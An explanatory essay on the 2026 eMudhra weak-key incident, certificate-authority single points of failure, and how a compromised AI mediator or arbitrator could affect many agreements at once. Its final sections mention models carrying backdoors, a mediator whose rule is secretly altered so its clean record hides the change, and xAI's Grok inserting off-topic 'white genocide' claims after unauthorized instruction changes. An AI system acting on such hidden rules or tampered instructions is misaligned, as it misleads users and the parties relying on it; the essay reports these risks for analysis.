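Even when d is enormous, a computer can find Q quickly by doubling G to get 2G, doubling that to get 4G, and so on, then adding the results it needs. For d = 237, these are 128G, 64G, 32G, 8G, 4G and G. This takes far fewer steps than adding the copies one at a time.

Nobody knows a quick way to compute d from Q on an ordinary computer if d is large and random. On P-384, the curve eMudhra used, d should be a random number of about 116 digits. The best general methods would need about 2¹⁹² steps, a 58-digit number.

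eMudhra's eight private keys were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237, according to Okdiario's *La clave secreta era el número 4* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by Cloudflare. To recover them, an attacker can start with G, keep adding G, and compare each result with the public keys in the certificates. The first match comes at the fourth point and the last at the 237th. Even if he knows only that the keys are below 256, he never has to try more than 255 values. Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* reports that the researcher Scott Helme recovered all eight on his laptop in less than a second.

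Signatures made with a weak key still pass verification, so software would not have reported an error. Wayne found the flaw by checking the Common CA Database, the public register of intermediates, and proved it by signing a short message with each key. eMudhra said that Wayne had possibly used AI-assisted techniques, but the calculation does not need them. Anyone who thought of trying small numbers could have done the same as soon as the certificates were public.

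### A rehearsal that left a second set of keys

eMudhra published its full explanation on November 10, 2026. As Mahadik (2026) reports, the trouble began on April 30, 2025, at a key generation ceremony, the formal procedure in which a CA creates its signing keys. Staff correctly generated 16 key pairs in a hardware security module. Eight were elliptic-curve keys and eight used RSA, an older method. eMudhra intended them for its sites in the United States and the European Union.

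eMudhra had to get its intermediates cross-signed by another CA, Sectigo, before June 15, when a new rule would start requiring new intermediates to be dedicated to authenticating websites. Supply problems would have delayed moving the keys abroad inside their hardware, so the company created the keys at its existing data center and planned to transfer them once the new locations were certified.

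A hardware module can encrypt, or "wrap", a private key so that staff can carry it safely to another module, which decrypts or "unwraps" it. eMudhra's engineers wrote a Python script to do this and rehearsed wrapping and unwrapping in April, with the module's FIPS-approved mode, which follows a US government security standard, switched off. After unwrapping each key, the script misread its value from the attached computer's memory and created a new key from the wrong value. A P-384 private key takes up 48 bytes, but each of the eight elliptic-curve keys it created had a value that fits in one byte.

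The original keys were still intact, so eMudhra now had a strong and a weak version of each elliptic-curve key under almost identical labels. Staff picked the weak versions when they prepared the certificate requests. They did not test the strength of the keys or compare the public keys in the certificates with those from the ceremony. eMudhra acknowledged that either check would have exposed the mistake.

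Three weeks before the full report, in a statement quoted in Business Today's *eMudhra shares plunge 14%, take three day fall to 34%; here's why*, eMudhra had pointed out that the ceremony used modules certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3. The modules worked correctly, but that gave no protection once a script had built new keys from bad data.

Press accounts differ on how many keys the ceremony produced. Mahadik gives 16, citing eMudhra's report, while Help Net Security describes a batch of 24 intermediates, citing Mozilla's report. The 16 belong to two series, B and C. A third series of eight from the same day would explain the difference, but neither account mentions one. Both report that eight keys were weak, six for websites and two for code signing, which lets a computer check who published a piece of software.

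### How Sectigo's signature spread the trust

Sectigo cross-signed the weak intermediates in May 2025. Help Net Security reports that it cross-signed all eight, while Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust* mentions only some. Each cross-signature created a second certificate with the same weak public key, so a forged site certificate could lead back to either eMudhra's root, emSign ECC Root CA - G3, or Sectigo's root, AAA Certificate Services.

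Cross-signing helps a newer CA reach devices whose lists are too old to include its root, but it also exposes those devices to any defect in the intermediate. Protecting Sectigo's own root key could not prevent an attack, because Sectigo had vouched for another key that an attacker could guess.

The second route also complicated the repair. According to iTnews, Dennis Jackson, a cryptography engineer at Mozilla, suggested that people using the command-line tool curl on a Mac delete both roots from its list. Deleting only eMudhra's would have left the chain through Sectigo in place, but deleting Sectigo's can also block sites unrelated to eMudhra. Sectigo has since revoked its cross-signatures, but this protects only software that checks for revocation.

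Sectigo had the public keys when it signed, so it could have run the same test as Wayne. eMudhra's auditors could have run it too, yet the certificates passed two audit cycles. An auditor who examined only the records of the ceremony could have found nothing wrong, because the original keys were sound and the weak public keys were in the certificates.

India's Controller of Certifying Authorities receives eMudhra's audit reports every year. Apar Gupta, founder of India's Internet Freedom Foundation, said in NDTV's *eMudhra Security Lapse Raises Questions Over Audits, Cybersecurity Oversight* that the Controller must tell the public what it reviewed.

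### The failed signatures of 2025

eMudhra had a chance to discover the weak keys within weeks of creating them. On May 29, 2025, it published revocation lists for six new intermediates, and the signatures on all six lists failed verification. On June 3 a member of Sectigo's team emailed eMudhra to ask whether it had used the wrong private key. eMudhra's spam filter caught the message. After more than two days without a reply, the sender, rob (2025), in *eMudhra*, reported the silence in Mozilla's public incident tracker.

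A second *eMudhra* report by rob (2025) concerns the lists. eMudhra replied that a manual process had used the wrong key, and that it had signed the lists again on June 6 with the appropriate keys. The six intermediates in that case, labeled G3B and G3C, are the six website intermediates that turned out to have weak keys.

A revocation list passes verification only if the CA signed it with the private key that matches the public key in the intermediate's certificate. Sectigo had cross-signed the intermediates in May, so their certificates already contained the weak public keys. eMudhra must therefore have used the weak private keys to sign the replacement lists that passed, but not the earlier lists that failed. It had probably signed the earlier lists with the strong original keys, though its 2025 report says only that the keys came from the same issuing environment.

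Gupta also says that eMudhra re-signed the lists with the weak keys. The Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* reports that eMudhra admitted this, but the article describes a list for an older root, G1. Mozilla's tracker entries concern intermediates under G3, and the deduction from the signatures holds for them even without an admission.

The failed signatures were therefore an early sign of the flaw. rob was right to suspect that eMudhra had mixed up its keys, but the wrong keys were in the certificates. eMudhra assumed that the certificates were correct and changed the signatures to match. It then automated the signing and added a check that each new list matches its certificate, but a weak key passes that check.

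The public discussion did not address why a second set of keys existed. One participant asked how eMudhra handled its spam filters and was satisfied with the answer. Another entry, by naveen.ml (2025), in *eMudhra*, dealt with an intermediate generated on April 30 that the company had registered two days late. Mozilla's tracker lists all three cases as resolved. eMudhra said at the time that it was lucky that no customer yet had a certificate from the six intermediates. Replacing them that summer would therefore have disrupted nobody.

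### Four days in October

Chrome's root program received Wayne's report on a Saturday evening and released a block 100 minutes later. The times below come from Jackson and Cloudflare, as Okdiario and iTnews reported them.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 17, 18:05 | Chrome's root program receives the report |
| October 17, 19:45 | Chrome publishes its block |
| October 17, 20:06 | Mozilla receives the report |
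| October 17, 22:59 | Mozilla completes its block for Firefox |
| October 18 | eMudhra revokes the eight intermediates |
| October 19 | Apple blocks them; Android devices get a block through Google Play Services |
| October 19, about 17:00 | Cloudflare learns of the flaw |
| October 20 | Microsoft blocks them; Jackson makes the incident public |
| October 20, 19:20 | Cloudflare finishes repairing its servers |

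Browser makers could move this fast because blocking the intermediates disrupted almost no websites. eMudhra said it had put only one intermediate into production and had issued no customer certificates from any of them. With Symantec, Google and Mozilla had to weigh the risk of an attack against breaking thousands of sites.

The blocks did not reach all browser users immediately. Mint reports that Mozilla released special versions of Firefox for people whose settings prevent the browser from receiving its block list. Mediasat's *Eight TLS certificates with weak keys threaten internet security* (2026) describes Microsoft Edge on Windows 10 as an exception to the blocks because it was still connecting to 12 vulnerable test hosts when the news broke.

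### Removing the roots

Deciding what to do about the G3 root above the weak intermediates was harder. The root's own key was sound, and customers had working certificates from other intermediates. But by then several people had recovered the weak keys, and some had done so publicly. Mozilla removed the root to protect programs that ignore block lists, and Google scheduled the root's removal from Chrome for October 27, ten days after Wayne's report.

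This time eMudhra's customers bore the consequences of its mistake. The company said about 30,800 certificates had been issued under the affected hierarchies, all held by customers in the United States. Singh reports in *Eight eMudhra certificate authority keys compromised* that Google warned some legitimate sites could stop working in Chrome.

On October 22 eMudhra's board decided to leave the global website certificate business. It offered customers replacements from Sectigo and promised to keep its revocation services running until all its own certificates had expired or been replaced. According to UA.News' *eMudhra exits TLS business after weak keys incident*, its chairman, V. Srinivasan, said the company was leaving because the business brought in only 1% of revenue, the rules were becoming more complex and expensive to meet, and other organizations gave certificates away. A company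 can thus hold the power to impersonate every site on the web while earning very little from it. Although the business was small, eMudhra's shares fell 34% in three days, perhaps because investors feared for its larger electronic signature business, which it said ran on separate systems.

Mozilla had decided to keep eMudhra's older root, G1, for the time being, but on November 4 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting G1 certificates with timestamps later than November 16. Google's reason was that eMudhra had not given satisfactory answers about how it handled its keys.

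Those doubts proved justified on November 7, when eMudhra revoked eight RSA key pairs. On October 19 it had stated that its RSA keys were unaffected because they had taken a different path through the code. In its November 10 report, eMudhra explained that the script had read these keys back in the same way. The script had not shortened them, but it had left their private values in the memory of an ordinary program on the ceremony computer. When eMudhra moved the keys to their new location in July 2025, the standard import method failed, and staff used a custom process instead. The company could not reliably show that it had followed its own rules for moving keys.

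One of these RSA intermediates had issued 130 of the 195 customer certificates that eMudhra listed, for names belonging to universities, colleges, a county and eMudhra itself. Those sites relied for three weeks on an assurance that eMudhra later had to withdraw.

### Software that the blocks did not reach

Certificate Transparency gave users of the main browsers some protection even before anyone knew of the flaw, because those browsers reject site certificates that lack log timestamps. Google said no certificates from the six website intermediates had appeared in the logs before its block, according to The New Indian Express' *How a flaw in eMudhra’s digital keys raised concerns over internet security* (2026). So unless log operators helped conceal a forgery, it is very unlikely that anyone used the keys against people whose browsers enforce this rule.

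Many other programs have neither this protection nor a block list. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography code, expects the clean-up to take a long time. Mediasat reports that the difficult cases he lists are connected household devices, forgotten Linux machines, command-line tools with their own root lists, and containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. A container can include a root list that nobody has looked at since the container was built.

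Many people have to act for a fix to take effect. Go's maintainers, for example, quickly released a version that rejects the eight intermediates. But The Free Press Journal notes that the fix does not reach existing programs until developers rebuild them with the new version. Users then have to install the rebuilt programs.

In Mint's *Google, Apple and Mozilla block 8 eMudhra certificates over weak keys* (2026), Valsorda warned that this clean-up could be harder than the one after Heartbleed, a 2014 bug that let attackers read secrets from the memory of web servers. After Heartbleed, a bank could repair its own servers and replace its own certificates. It can't protect customers in a similar way from a forgery signed with eMudhra's keys, because whatever software the customers use has to be fixed.

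Servers can be exposed too. In mutual TLS, a server also requests a certificate from the client, often as a login. If the server accepts certificates from any widely trusted CA, an attacker might use a weak key to create a valid one. Cloudflare told customers who use mutual TLS to review which CAs they trust for this purpose.

Cloudflare's own systems had accepted the weak intermediates, and its engineers needed more than 26 hours to finish repairing its servers. The company told customers to expect errors as they updated their own systems, and warned them not to turn off certificate checks to get rid of the errors.

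The two code-signing intermediates created a different risk. Microsoft's software trusted them, and India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, warned that attackers could use the keys to make malicious software look as if it came from a trusted publisher. An attacker would only have to persuade someone to run a file, without intercepting any traffic. Google's search of the logs covered only the six website intermediates, so it could not show whether anyone had used the code-signing keys this way.

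### What Cloudflare measured

On October 30 Cloudflare published two sets of measurements, which Okdiario summarizes. For the first, Cloudflare counted each time its outgoing proxies tried to connect to a server that presented one of the weak intermediates. There were about 22,000 attempts in the week after October 21, and two thirds were visits to websites set up to test for the flaw.

Nearly all the rest involved servers whose own certificates were signed by one of the weak intermediates. eMudhra said it had never issued such certificates, so other people had presumably made them with the recovered keys. Some were valid for more than two years, longer than the rules allow for any public CA. About 160 connections named domains belonging to other organizations, including some for household devices. Cloudflare thought these servers were using a default setting, not trying to intercept its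 traffic. Every client that checked the certificate rejected it.

The second measurement tested visitors' software. Cloudflare added two invisible requests to some of the pages it uses to tell people from bots. One went to a server with an eMudhra certificate and the other, for comparison, to a server with a normal one. If both succeeded, the visitor's software still trusted the weak chain.

After 50 million of these probes, Cloudflare found that most up-to-date browsers rejected the chain, but bots and old browsers often did not. Android WebView, which displays web pages inside other apps, still accepted it in 30% to 40% of cases, according to Cloudflare's text. Cloudflare's chart showed 20% to 30% for visitors with no signs of being bots and 45% to 50% for those with such signs. On large networks, more than half of the probes succeeded for both kinds of visitor.

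These percentages do not measure the share of people at risk. Cloudflare described the traffic as heavily skewed, could not confirm which visitors were bots, and changed the test several times between October 23 and 27. The probes also ran only in software that executes JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. This excludes most payment terminals, background services and command-line tools, the systems least likely to have received a fix. The test can show that the weak chain was still widely accepted two weeks after the first block, but it provides little evidence about the software that most worried Valsorda.

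### Whether anyone used the keys before Wayne

No one has found evidence of malicious use. eMudhra said it knew of none, Cloudflare saw no signs of it on its network, and CERT-In said that public disclosures up to October 21 had not confirmed any. India's information technology ministry called the impact on Indian sites very limited and very short, but Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Indian firm's key-making error leaves holes* says the ministry's basis for this was unclear. Attackers could have exploited the keys at any time after April 2025, and a forgery aimed at software that does not check the logs would not appear in any public record.

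There is also less evidence to search than there was at DigiNotar, where investigators had the company's hacked servers and its log of browsers' status checks. Someone with eMudhra's keys could have forged certificates on their own computer and left out the address that browsers use to check for revocation.

eMudhra hired the accounting firm KPMG as an independent reviewer, with a report due by December 4. KPMG can examine how the company handled its keys, but a forger who never touched eMudhra's systems would have left nothing in its records.

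## What the certificate cases have in common and where they differ

eMudhra had few website customers, but its weak keys put visitors to every website at risk. Let's Encrypt's 2020 bug endangered hardly anyone, but revoking all the affected certificates on time would have disrupted a large part of the web. Both companies fit the phrase "single point of failure", which covers two different problems. A measure that reduces one of them can make the other worse.

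| Case | Cause | Time to discovery | Who discovered it | Who was exposed | Who bore the cost of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | An intruder signed forged certificates | 9 days inside the company, 49 in public | Staff, then a Gmail user in Iran | Visitors to any website, mainly Google users in Iran | The Dutch state and DigiNotar's customers |
| Comodo, 2011 | An attacker used a partner's login | Hours | Comodo | Users of Google, Yahoo, Skype, Microsoft and Mozilla sites | Comodo and browser makers |
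| Symantec, 2017 | Partners issued certificates without proper oversight | Not established | A poster on a public forum | Visitors to any website | Site owners with Symantec certificates |
| Let's Encrypt, 2020 | A bug skipped some checks of owners' wishes | Over six months | An engineer, after a user's report | Domains that had excluded Let's Encrypt, and their visitors | Let's Encrypt and site owners |
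| DigiCert, 2024 | Software left out a required underscore | Almost five years | DigiCert, after a researcher's questions | Domains that let users create subdomains, and their visitors | 6,807 customers |
| Fina, 2025 | Staff issued test certificates for another company's address | 18 months | Outsiders searching public logs | Users of 1.1.1.1 whose software trusted Fina | Fina, Microsoft and Cloudflare |
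| eMudhra, 2026 | A script created guessable keys | 17 months | An outside researcher | Visitors to any website | Customers, and everyone maintaining software that trusted the keys |

Outsiders helped discover every failure except Comodo's. Audits were a poor substitute for outside scrutiny, since DigiNotar, Fina and eMudhra all passed theirs. According to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* (2026), eMudhra pointed out that the industry's rules did not require a CA to test the strength of its keys. An auditor who checks a company against the rules can easily miss a fault that the rules do not cover.

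In *March 2026 Mozilla News*, Wilson (2026) lists 75 compliance incidents and observes that the typical cause has shifted from manual mistakes to the way CAs design, connect and configure their automated systems. A programming mistake affects every certificate that passes through the faulty code, whereas a clerk's mistake may affect just one. Comodo had to revoke nine certificates in 2011, while Let's Encrypt listed three million for revocation in 2020.

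In most of the cases, the CA's customers did much of the repair work. In July 2026, the Greek academic CA HARICA twice had to revoke certificates it had issued in breach of its own policy. CESNET told Czech network administrators to renew their certificates even if they had already done so after the first incident.

Seven well-known failures cannot show how often CAs fail. The table also leaves out any faults that nobody has found.

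### When any authority can endanger everyone

An attacker needs only one trusted CA to fail, as DigiNotar and eMudhra did, because any trusted CA can sign a certificate for any website. Chuat and Krähenbühl (2021), in *F-PKI*, blame the rigid way browsers handle trust. A browser treats all accepted CAs as equally reliable and cannot simply rank a doubtful one lower.

Suppose there are n CAs, each with the same chance q of a serious failure in a given year, and that the failures are independent, so that one makes another no more or less likely. Each CA gets through the year safely with probability 1 − q, and all of them do with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one fails is therefore

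1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 0.1% and n is 100, this comes to about 9.5%. Each CA would fail once in a thousand years on average, but the hundred together would have about one failure a decade.

A hundred is a reasonable round number for n. *DTKI* (Yu, Cheval and Ryan, 2016) puts the number of root certificates in a typical copy of Firefox at about 100, though one company can own several. *How Bengaluru company's key-making error left gaping holes in web security* (Hindustan Times, 2026) gives the number of trusted CAs as several dozen. If n includes everyone who can sign, it is much larger. In 2013, 683 organizations held signing certificates, and for that n the same q gives a chance of almost 50% a year.

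The value of q is harder to estimate. Bug's *Google odbacuje traljave certifikatore*, a Croatian report, cites Google as saying that some CA loses browsers' trust about once every 15 months. Spread over 100 CAs, that is 0.8% per CA each year, and the chance of at least one such event in a year is about 55%. But this rate doesn't measure how often CAs endanger users. Google dropped Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock in 2025 for repeated rule-breaking, including 247 Chunghwa certificates with badly structured names, and its decision did not depend on forged certificates. Comodo kept browsers' trust even though it had issued forged certificates.

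CAs also differ in quality. If each has its own failure probability, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

Suppose 99 CAs each have a 0.1% chance of failing and one careless CA has a 5% chance. The chance that at least one fails is about 14%. Removing the careless CA brings it down to 9.4%, and browser makers would have to remove about 50 of the others to get the same reduction.

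This helps explain why browser makers remove small CAs with poor records even when nobody has attacked them. In SC Media's *Google to drop trust of Chunghwa and NetLock certificates from Chrome* (2025), Google says it weighed the two companies' conduct against "the inherent risk each publicly-trusted CA poses to the internet". A small CA also provides less benefit to offset that risk.

The assumption that CAs fail independently is also doubtful. In April 2026 SSL.com reported a fault involving EJBCA, a software package that several CAs use. A CA has to check from its own network that a customer controls a domain, then confirm the result from other places on the internet. EJBCA's automated ordering service had accepted the remote results alone. In *EJBCA*, a post to a Mozilla mailing list, Wayne (2026) urged other CAs that used the software to check their systems, noting that HARICA had reported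 the same fault.

Shared software does not by itself make it more likely that at least one CA will fail. If all 100 CAs in the first example always failed together, the chance of any failure in a year would be 0.1% instead of 9.5%, but a failure would leave no working alternative.

### When many sites depend on one authority

Symantec and Let's Encrypt illustrate a different problem. Each had so many customers that a failure, or a browser's response to one, could affect a large share of websites at once, even if nobody forged a certificate.

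A CA can also dominate one community without being large worldwide. DigiNotar was a small company, but the Dutch government relied on it heavily. eMudhra had a similar position at some American universities. Sada El-Balad's *أجهزة Apple قد توقف دعم مواقع تستخدم شهادات emSign اليوم الإثنين* (2026), which relays a Gizmodo report, describes warnings from Cornell and Stanford that Apple devices might reject sites with eMudhra certificates from November 30. Cornell got its certificates through a service called InCommon. Universities that share a purchasing arrangement can end up with the same CA without each seeking it out.

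If N = 10,000 relationships, such as those between websites and their CAs, each have a probability p = 1% of failing in a given year, the expected number of failures is Np = 100. This is true whether the relationships fail independently or all fail from one shared cause.

Independent failures and failures with a shared cause differ in how far the yearly total tends to be from 100. If the failures are independent, the variance is Np(1 − p) = 99, and the standard deviation, its square root, is about 10. Nearly every year would have between 70 and 130 failures. If they all share one cause, there is a 99% chance that nothing fails and a 1% chance that all 10,000 fail. The variance is then N²p(1 − p) = 990,000, and the standard deviation is about 995.

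Most real arrangements fall somewhere between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two relationships, where 0 means they are uncorrelated and 1 means they always fail together. Each relationship contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total. Each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds a further ρp(1 − p), because failures that tend to coincide push the total further from its average. Adding these up gives

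Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With 10,000 relationships, even a small correlation matters. If ρ is only 0.01, the standard deviation rises from about 10 to about 100.

A rare shared failure can produce a much larger correlation than that. Suppose an event that breaks all 10,000 relationships has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and independent faults bring each relationship's total risk to 1%. The shared event accounts for only 10 of the 100 failures expected each year, but it raises ρ to about 0.1 and the standard deviation to about 313. An observer could watch this system for decades, see about 90 scattered failures a year, and have no reason to suspect the shared risk existed.

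### When failing together does more harm

If 10,000 failures always did 100 times as much harm as 100, correlation between failures would not change the expected harm. Some people would still prefer harm that varies less, as people do when they buy insurance. Expected harm rises only if each additional simultaneous failure makes the others worse, or if depending on one intermediary makes failure more likely.

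Limited repair capacity is the clearest example. Suppose technicians can repair c relationships a week and X fail at once. The last customer waits X/c weeks and the average customer about half that, so the total waiting time is about X²/(2c) weeks. Doubling the number of failures therefore quadruples the waiting. The average of X² is the variance plus the square of the mean, which gives

Expected waiting = (variance + mean²)/(2c)

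If technicians can repair 200 relationships a week, the total expected wait with independent failures is about 25 weeks, even if all of a year's failures happen on the same day. With one shared cause, it is 2,500 weeks, although the expected number of failures is the same.

Preparation can raise c considerably. DigiCert's customers could not replace 83,267 certificates within 24 hours in 2024, but SSL.com revoked 1.7 million within 24 hours after the EJBCA fault. Wayne called this a success for mass revocation planning, though he gave no figure for sites that lost service. Mozilla (2025) had given CAs until December 1, 2025, to cover such planning in their published practices. SSL.com also had the advantage that the fault was in an ACME service, whose customers can automate replacement.

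eMudhra's customers had only about 30,000 certificates to replace. Many in the United States were still moving to new suppliers as Apple's deadline approached, six weeks after the flaw became public. The number of certificates was a poor guide to how long the repair would take.

Substitutes can fail at the same time as the original. A site that kept a HARICA certificate as a backup for SSL.com would have had little protection from a fault in software both CAs used. Common ownership can have the same effect. According to Tom's Hardware's *WoSign, StartCom Certificates Won't Work In Chrome 61 And Beyond*, the Chinese CA WoSign secretly bought another CA, StartCom. WoSign had also backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated signing method. When browsers removed both companies, customers who used one as a backup for the other lost both.

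A larger intermediary may also attract more attacks, which raises p, depending on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants to impersonate Google gains little by choosing the largest CA, because a fraudulent certificate from the smallest CA works in any software that trusts that CA. But an attacker who wants to cause widespread outages would gain much more by disabling a CA that millions of sites use.

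Large CAs do get attacked. *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise (Mozilla Bug 2033170)* (NewMaxx, 2026) summarizes an attack that began with a malicious file sent to DigiCert's customer support chat. The attacker obtained 27 code-signing certificates and used them to sign malware. An outside researcher told DigiCert about it. This case does not show that DigiCert's size drew the attacker, who may have wanted only certificates that Windows would accept. The value of p is also not fixed, because AI systems became much better at finding and exploiting security flaws in 2026, and attackers can use them against CAs of any size.

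### The case for one well-run authority

Replacing a hundred CAs with one would greatly reduce the risk of forged certificates if the one were as reliable as the average of the hundred. If each CA had a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, the annual chance of a failure that exposed all users would fall from 9.5% to 0.1%. The single CA would have to be 95 times as likely to fail as each of the hundred for the risk to be the same as before.

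A single CA would also be easier to inspect. Besides the 75 incidents, Wilson lists 30 requests to add CA certificates to Mozilla's program, at various stages of review. Specialists who now divide their time among dozens of companies could study one company's code, staff and key ceremonies in depth. A fix at that company would reach all its users, whereas now each CA running faulty shared software has to discover that it is affected and install its own repair.

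The cases give this argument some support. The three CAs that left users most exposed to impersonation (DigiNotar, Fina and eMudhra) were all small in the market for website certificates. Comodo and Let's Encrypt, both large, reacted quickly once they found their problems. But Symantec and DigiCert were also large, and outsiders had to draw attention to their faults, so a company that can afford good security won't necessarily pay for it.

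The threat of removing a CA is also weaker when a few CAs serve most of the market, as the Comodo and Symantec cases suggest. If an inspector finds a serious fault at the only CA, its customers have no other CA to move to. A single company is easier to inspect, but that is less useful if nobody can act on the findings.

Relying on a single CA would also carry a political risk, because every country would be exposed to the decisions of whichever government had power over that CA. Yu and colleagues noted in 2016 that most CAs in browsers were American, so a Russian bank serving only Russian customers had to rely on an American company. Trade sanctions could stop the company from serving the bank, however well it protected its keys.

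Removing weak CAs can increase market concentration. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, and eMudhra offered its customers replacements from Sectigo. Sectigo had already acquired Entrust's public certificate business at the beginning of 2025, according to Biometric Update. Each removal left one fewer company that could endanger every website, but gave the remaining companies more customers.

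Requiring several CAs to agree can limit the power of each one without reducing their number. Yu and colleagues describe one such proposal, ARPKI, in which a site owner names several service providers and an attack succeeds only if all of them collude. If three providers each have an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that all three are compromised that year is one in a billion. However, all three must take part whenever the owner registers or updates a certificate, so an outage at any one of them can delay the registration or update.

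Chuat and Krähenbühl propose a less demanding arrangement, in which browsers rank CAs. For each site, the browser treats some CAs as highly trusted and accepts certificates from the others only if they do not contradict those from the highly trusted CAs. A bank with a certificate from a highly trusted CA could state in it which CAs may sign for the bank. A server that collects certificates from the public logs would send the browser the relevant ones and prove that it had left none out. The browser would then reject a forgery from any other CA.

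If only five of the 100 CAs were highly trusted for the bank's name, the chance that one of them failed in a given year would be about 0.5%, compared with 9.5% for the whole list. The other 95 could stay in business without endangering the bank, as long as the servers that supply the proofs were sound. But browsers would consider only the restrictions in certificates from highly trusted CAs, so owners who wanted the protection would have a good reason to buy from the same five companies.

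## How the failure of one AI mediator could reach many agreements

No AI mediator in late 2026 is publicly known to have nearly the reach of a large CA, so a failure that upsets thousands of agreements at once is still hypothetical. Existing products handle small disputes, mostly in early trials, and a person usually oversees the result. But researchers and companies have proposed systems that many parties would share, and faults in popular AI models have already reached many users at once.

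### AI mediators in use

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a major US provider of private dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. An arbitrator decides a dispute, while a mediator helps the parties settle it themselves, but the parties rely on both to be impartial. The tool handles two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, according to the launch statement from the AAA and its international branch (AAA-ICDR, 2025).

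Parties using the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) AI arbitrator upload their arguments and evidence, then check the system's summary. A human arbitrator approves the structure of the legal analysis, the system drafts an award, and the arbitrator revises it or leaves it unchanged. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, and that early tests suggested cost savings of 35% to 45%. By March 2026 the tool had not yet produced its first award, partly because both sides must agree to use it, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In September, Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) still described it as a product for documents-only construction disputes.

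Dyspute.ai offers a system called Adri for everyday disputes, such as a landlord's refusal to return a deposit. MedAItion's *Meet Adri* describes how Adri questions each party privately and then proposes a settlement, which either can reject. The first version ran without human involvement, and testers said they would feel more comfortable with a person somewhere in the process. Since January 2026 the company has offered a rebuilt version to professional mediators, who can watch each case and step in. Its trials were only beginning to produce data from real cases.

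Current systems may be unable to handle harder disputes. *ProMediConv* (2026) tested language models on 972 mediation cases in a Chinese legal setting and found persistent limitations in complex cases.

Some parties may already depend on AI without knowing it, because an arbitrator can consult a chatbot privately. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that it is unclear how many arbitrators do this, because arbitration is confidential. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the plaintiff accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a 2024 dispute. A federal court in California dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the accusation.

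The Quebec Superior Court annulled an award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* because the arbitrator had improperly delegated the decision to AI. Mayer Brown, which published *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026), first discussed the case in May 2026. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when an award has no glaring mistakes. If many arbitrators consult the same chatbot, their awards already share a possible cause of error.

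Lawmakers and arbitration bodies want people to keep making the decisions. From January 1, 2027, California will forbid arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. The International Chamber of Commerce is preparing a protocol with a similar aim (Bolado, 2026, *ICC AI Protocol Seeks To Preserve Arbitrators' Authority*). Such rules may slow the spread of AI arbitrators, but they do little about shared errors if human arbitrators approve nearly all AI drafts.

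### A mediator that plays for the parties

Game theorists use "mediator" in a narrower sense. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the mediator that Monderer and Tennenholtz studied, which can act for any player who asks but cannot force anyone to use it.

Suppose two firms trade, and each can honour the deal or cheat. Each gains 3 if both honour it and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. Each firm does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up with 1.

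The mediator chooses for any firm that delegates to it, under a rule it announces in advance. It honours the deal if both firms delegate, and if only one does, it cheats on that firm's behalf. If firm B delegates, firm A gains 3 by delegating too. If A chooses for itself, it gains 1 by cheating and nothing by honouring the deal. A therefore delegates, and B has the same reason to.

This game is a form of the prisoner's dilemma, one of four games in which *CoopEval* (2026) tests ways of sustaining cooperation between AI agents. In the simulated market of *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), agents propose designs for a mediator and vote on them. The winning design governs every mediated trade in the session, so a flaw in it would affect all those trades.

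The theory assumes that the mediator always follows its rule. Suppose someone secretly changes the second half of the rule, so that the mediator honours the deal for a firm that delegates alone. A firm that knows about the change can cheat and gain 5 at the expense of any partner that trusts the mediator. As long as all firms delegate, the mediator never applies that half of the rule, so a perfect record would not reveal the change.

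### A model that sees both sides' secrets

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mediator for parties who need to compare information they do not want to show each other. An AI model would read both sides' secrets and reveal only an answer of a kind they had agreed to allow. Two research groups, for example, could learn whether they were working on the same problem without disclosing their projects to each other. They would first agree on the model, its instructions, the form of the inputs and the permitted outputs, in this case yes or no. The model would have to retain nothing afterwards.

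Cryptographic methods can already do this for well-defined calculations, such as which of two people is richer, and they come with mathematical proofs. A model can also compare two loosely written project descriptions, which cryptography can't practically do, but Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that a model offers weaker guarantees. They also assume that someone has already checked the model for backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger. When they tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on checking solutions to a puzzle similar to map colouring, it was right only 35% of the time, though a short conventional program can do this without error. Newer models may do much better.

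*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a prototype based on a similar idea. The prototype runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that other software on the machine can't read or alter. The processor signs an attestation, a statement of which code it is running, so each party can check that the agreed program handled its data. All parties have to trust the hardware maker and accept any attestation signed with its key.

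That key plays much the same role as a CA's root key. Someone who stole it could falsely attest that the agreed model had run. Two pairs of companies that had chosen different models and hosts could both be deceived if their processors came from the same maker.

### Altered instructions and bad updates

The operator of an AI service normally gives its model instructions that apply to every conversation, and can change them for all users at once. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's instructions without authorization.

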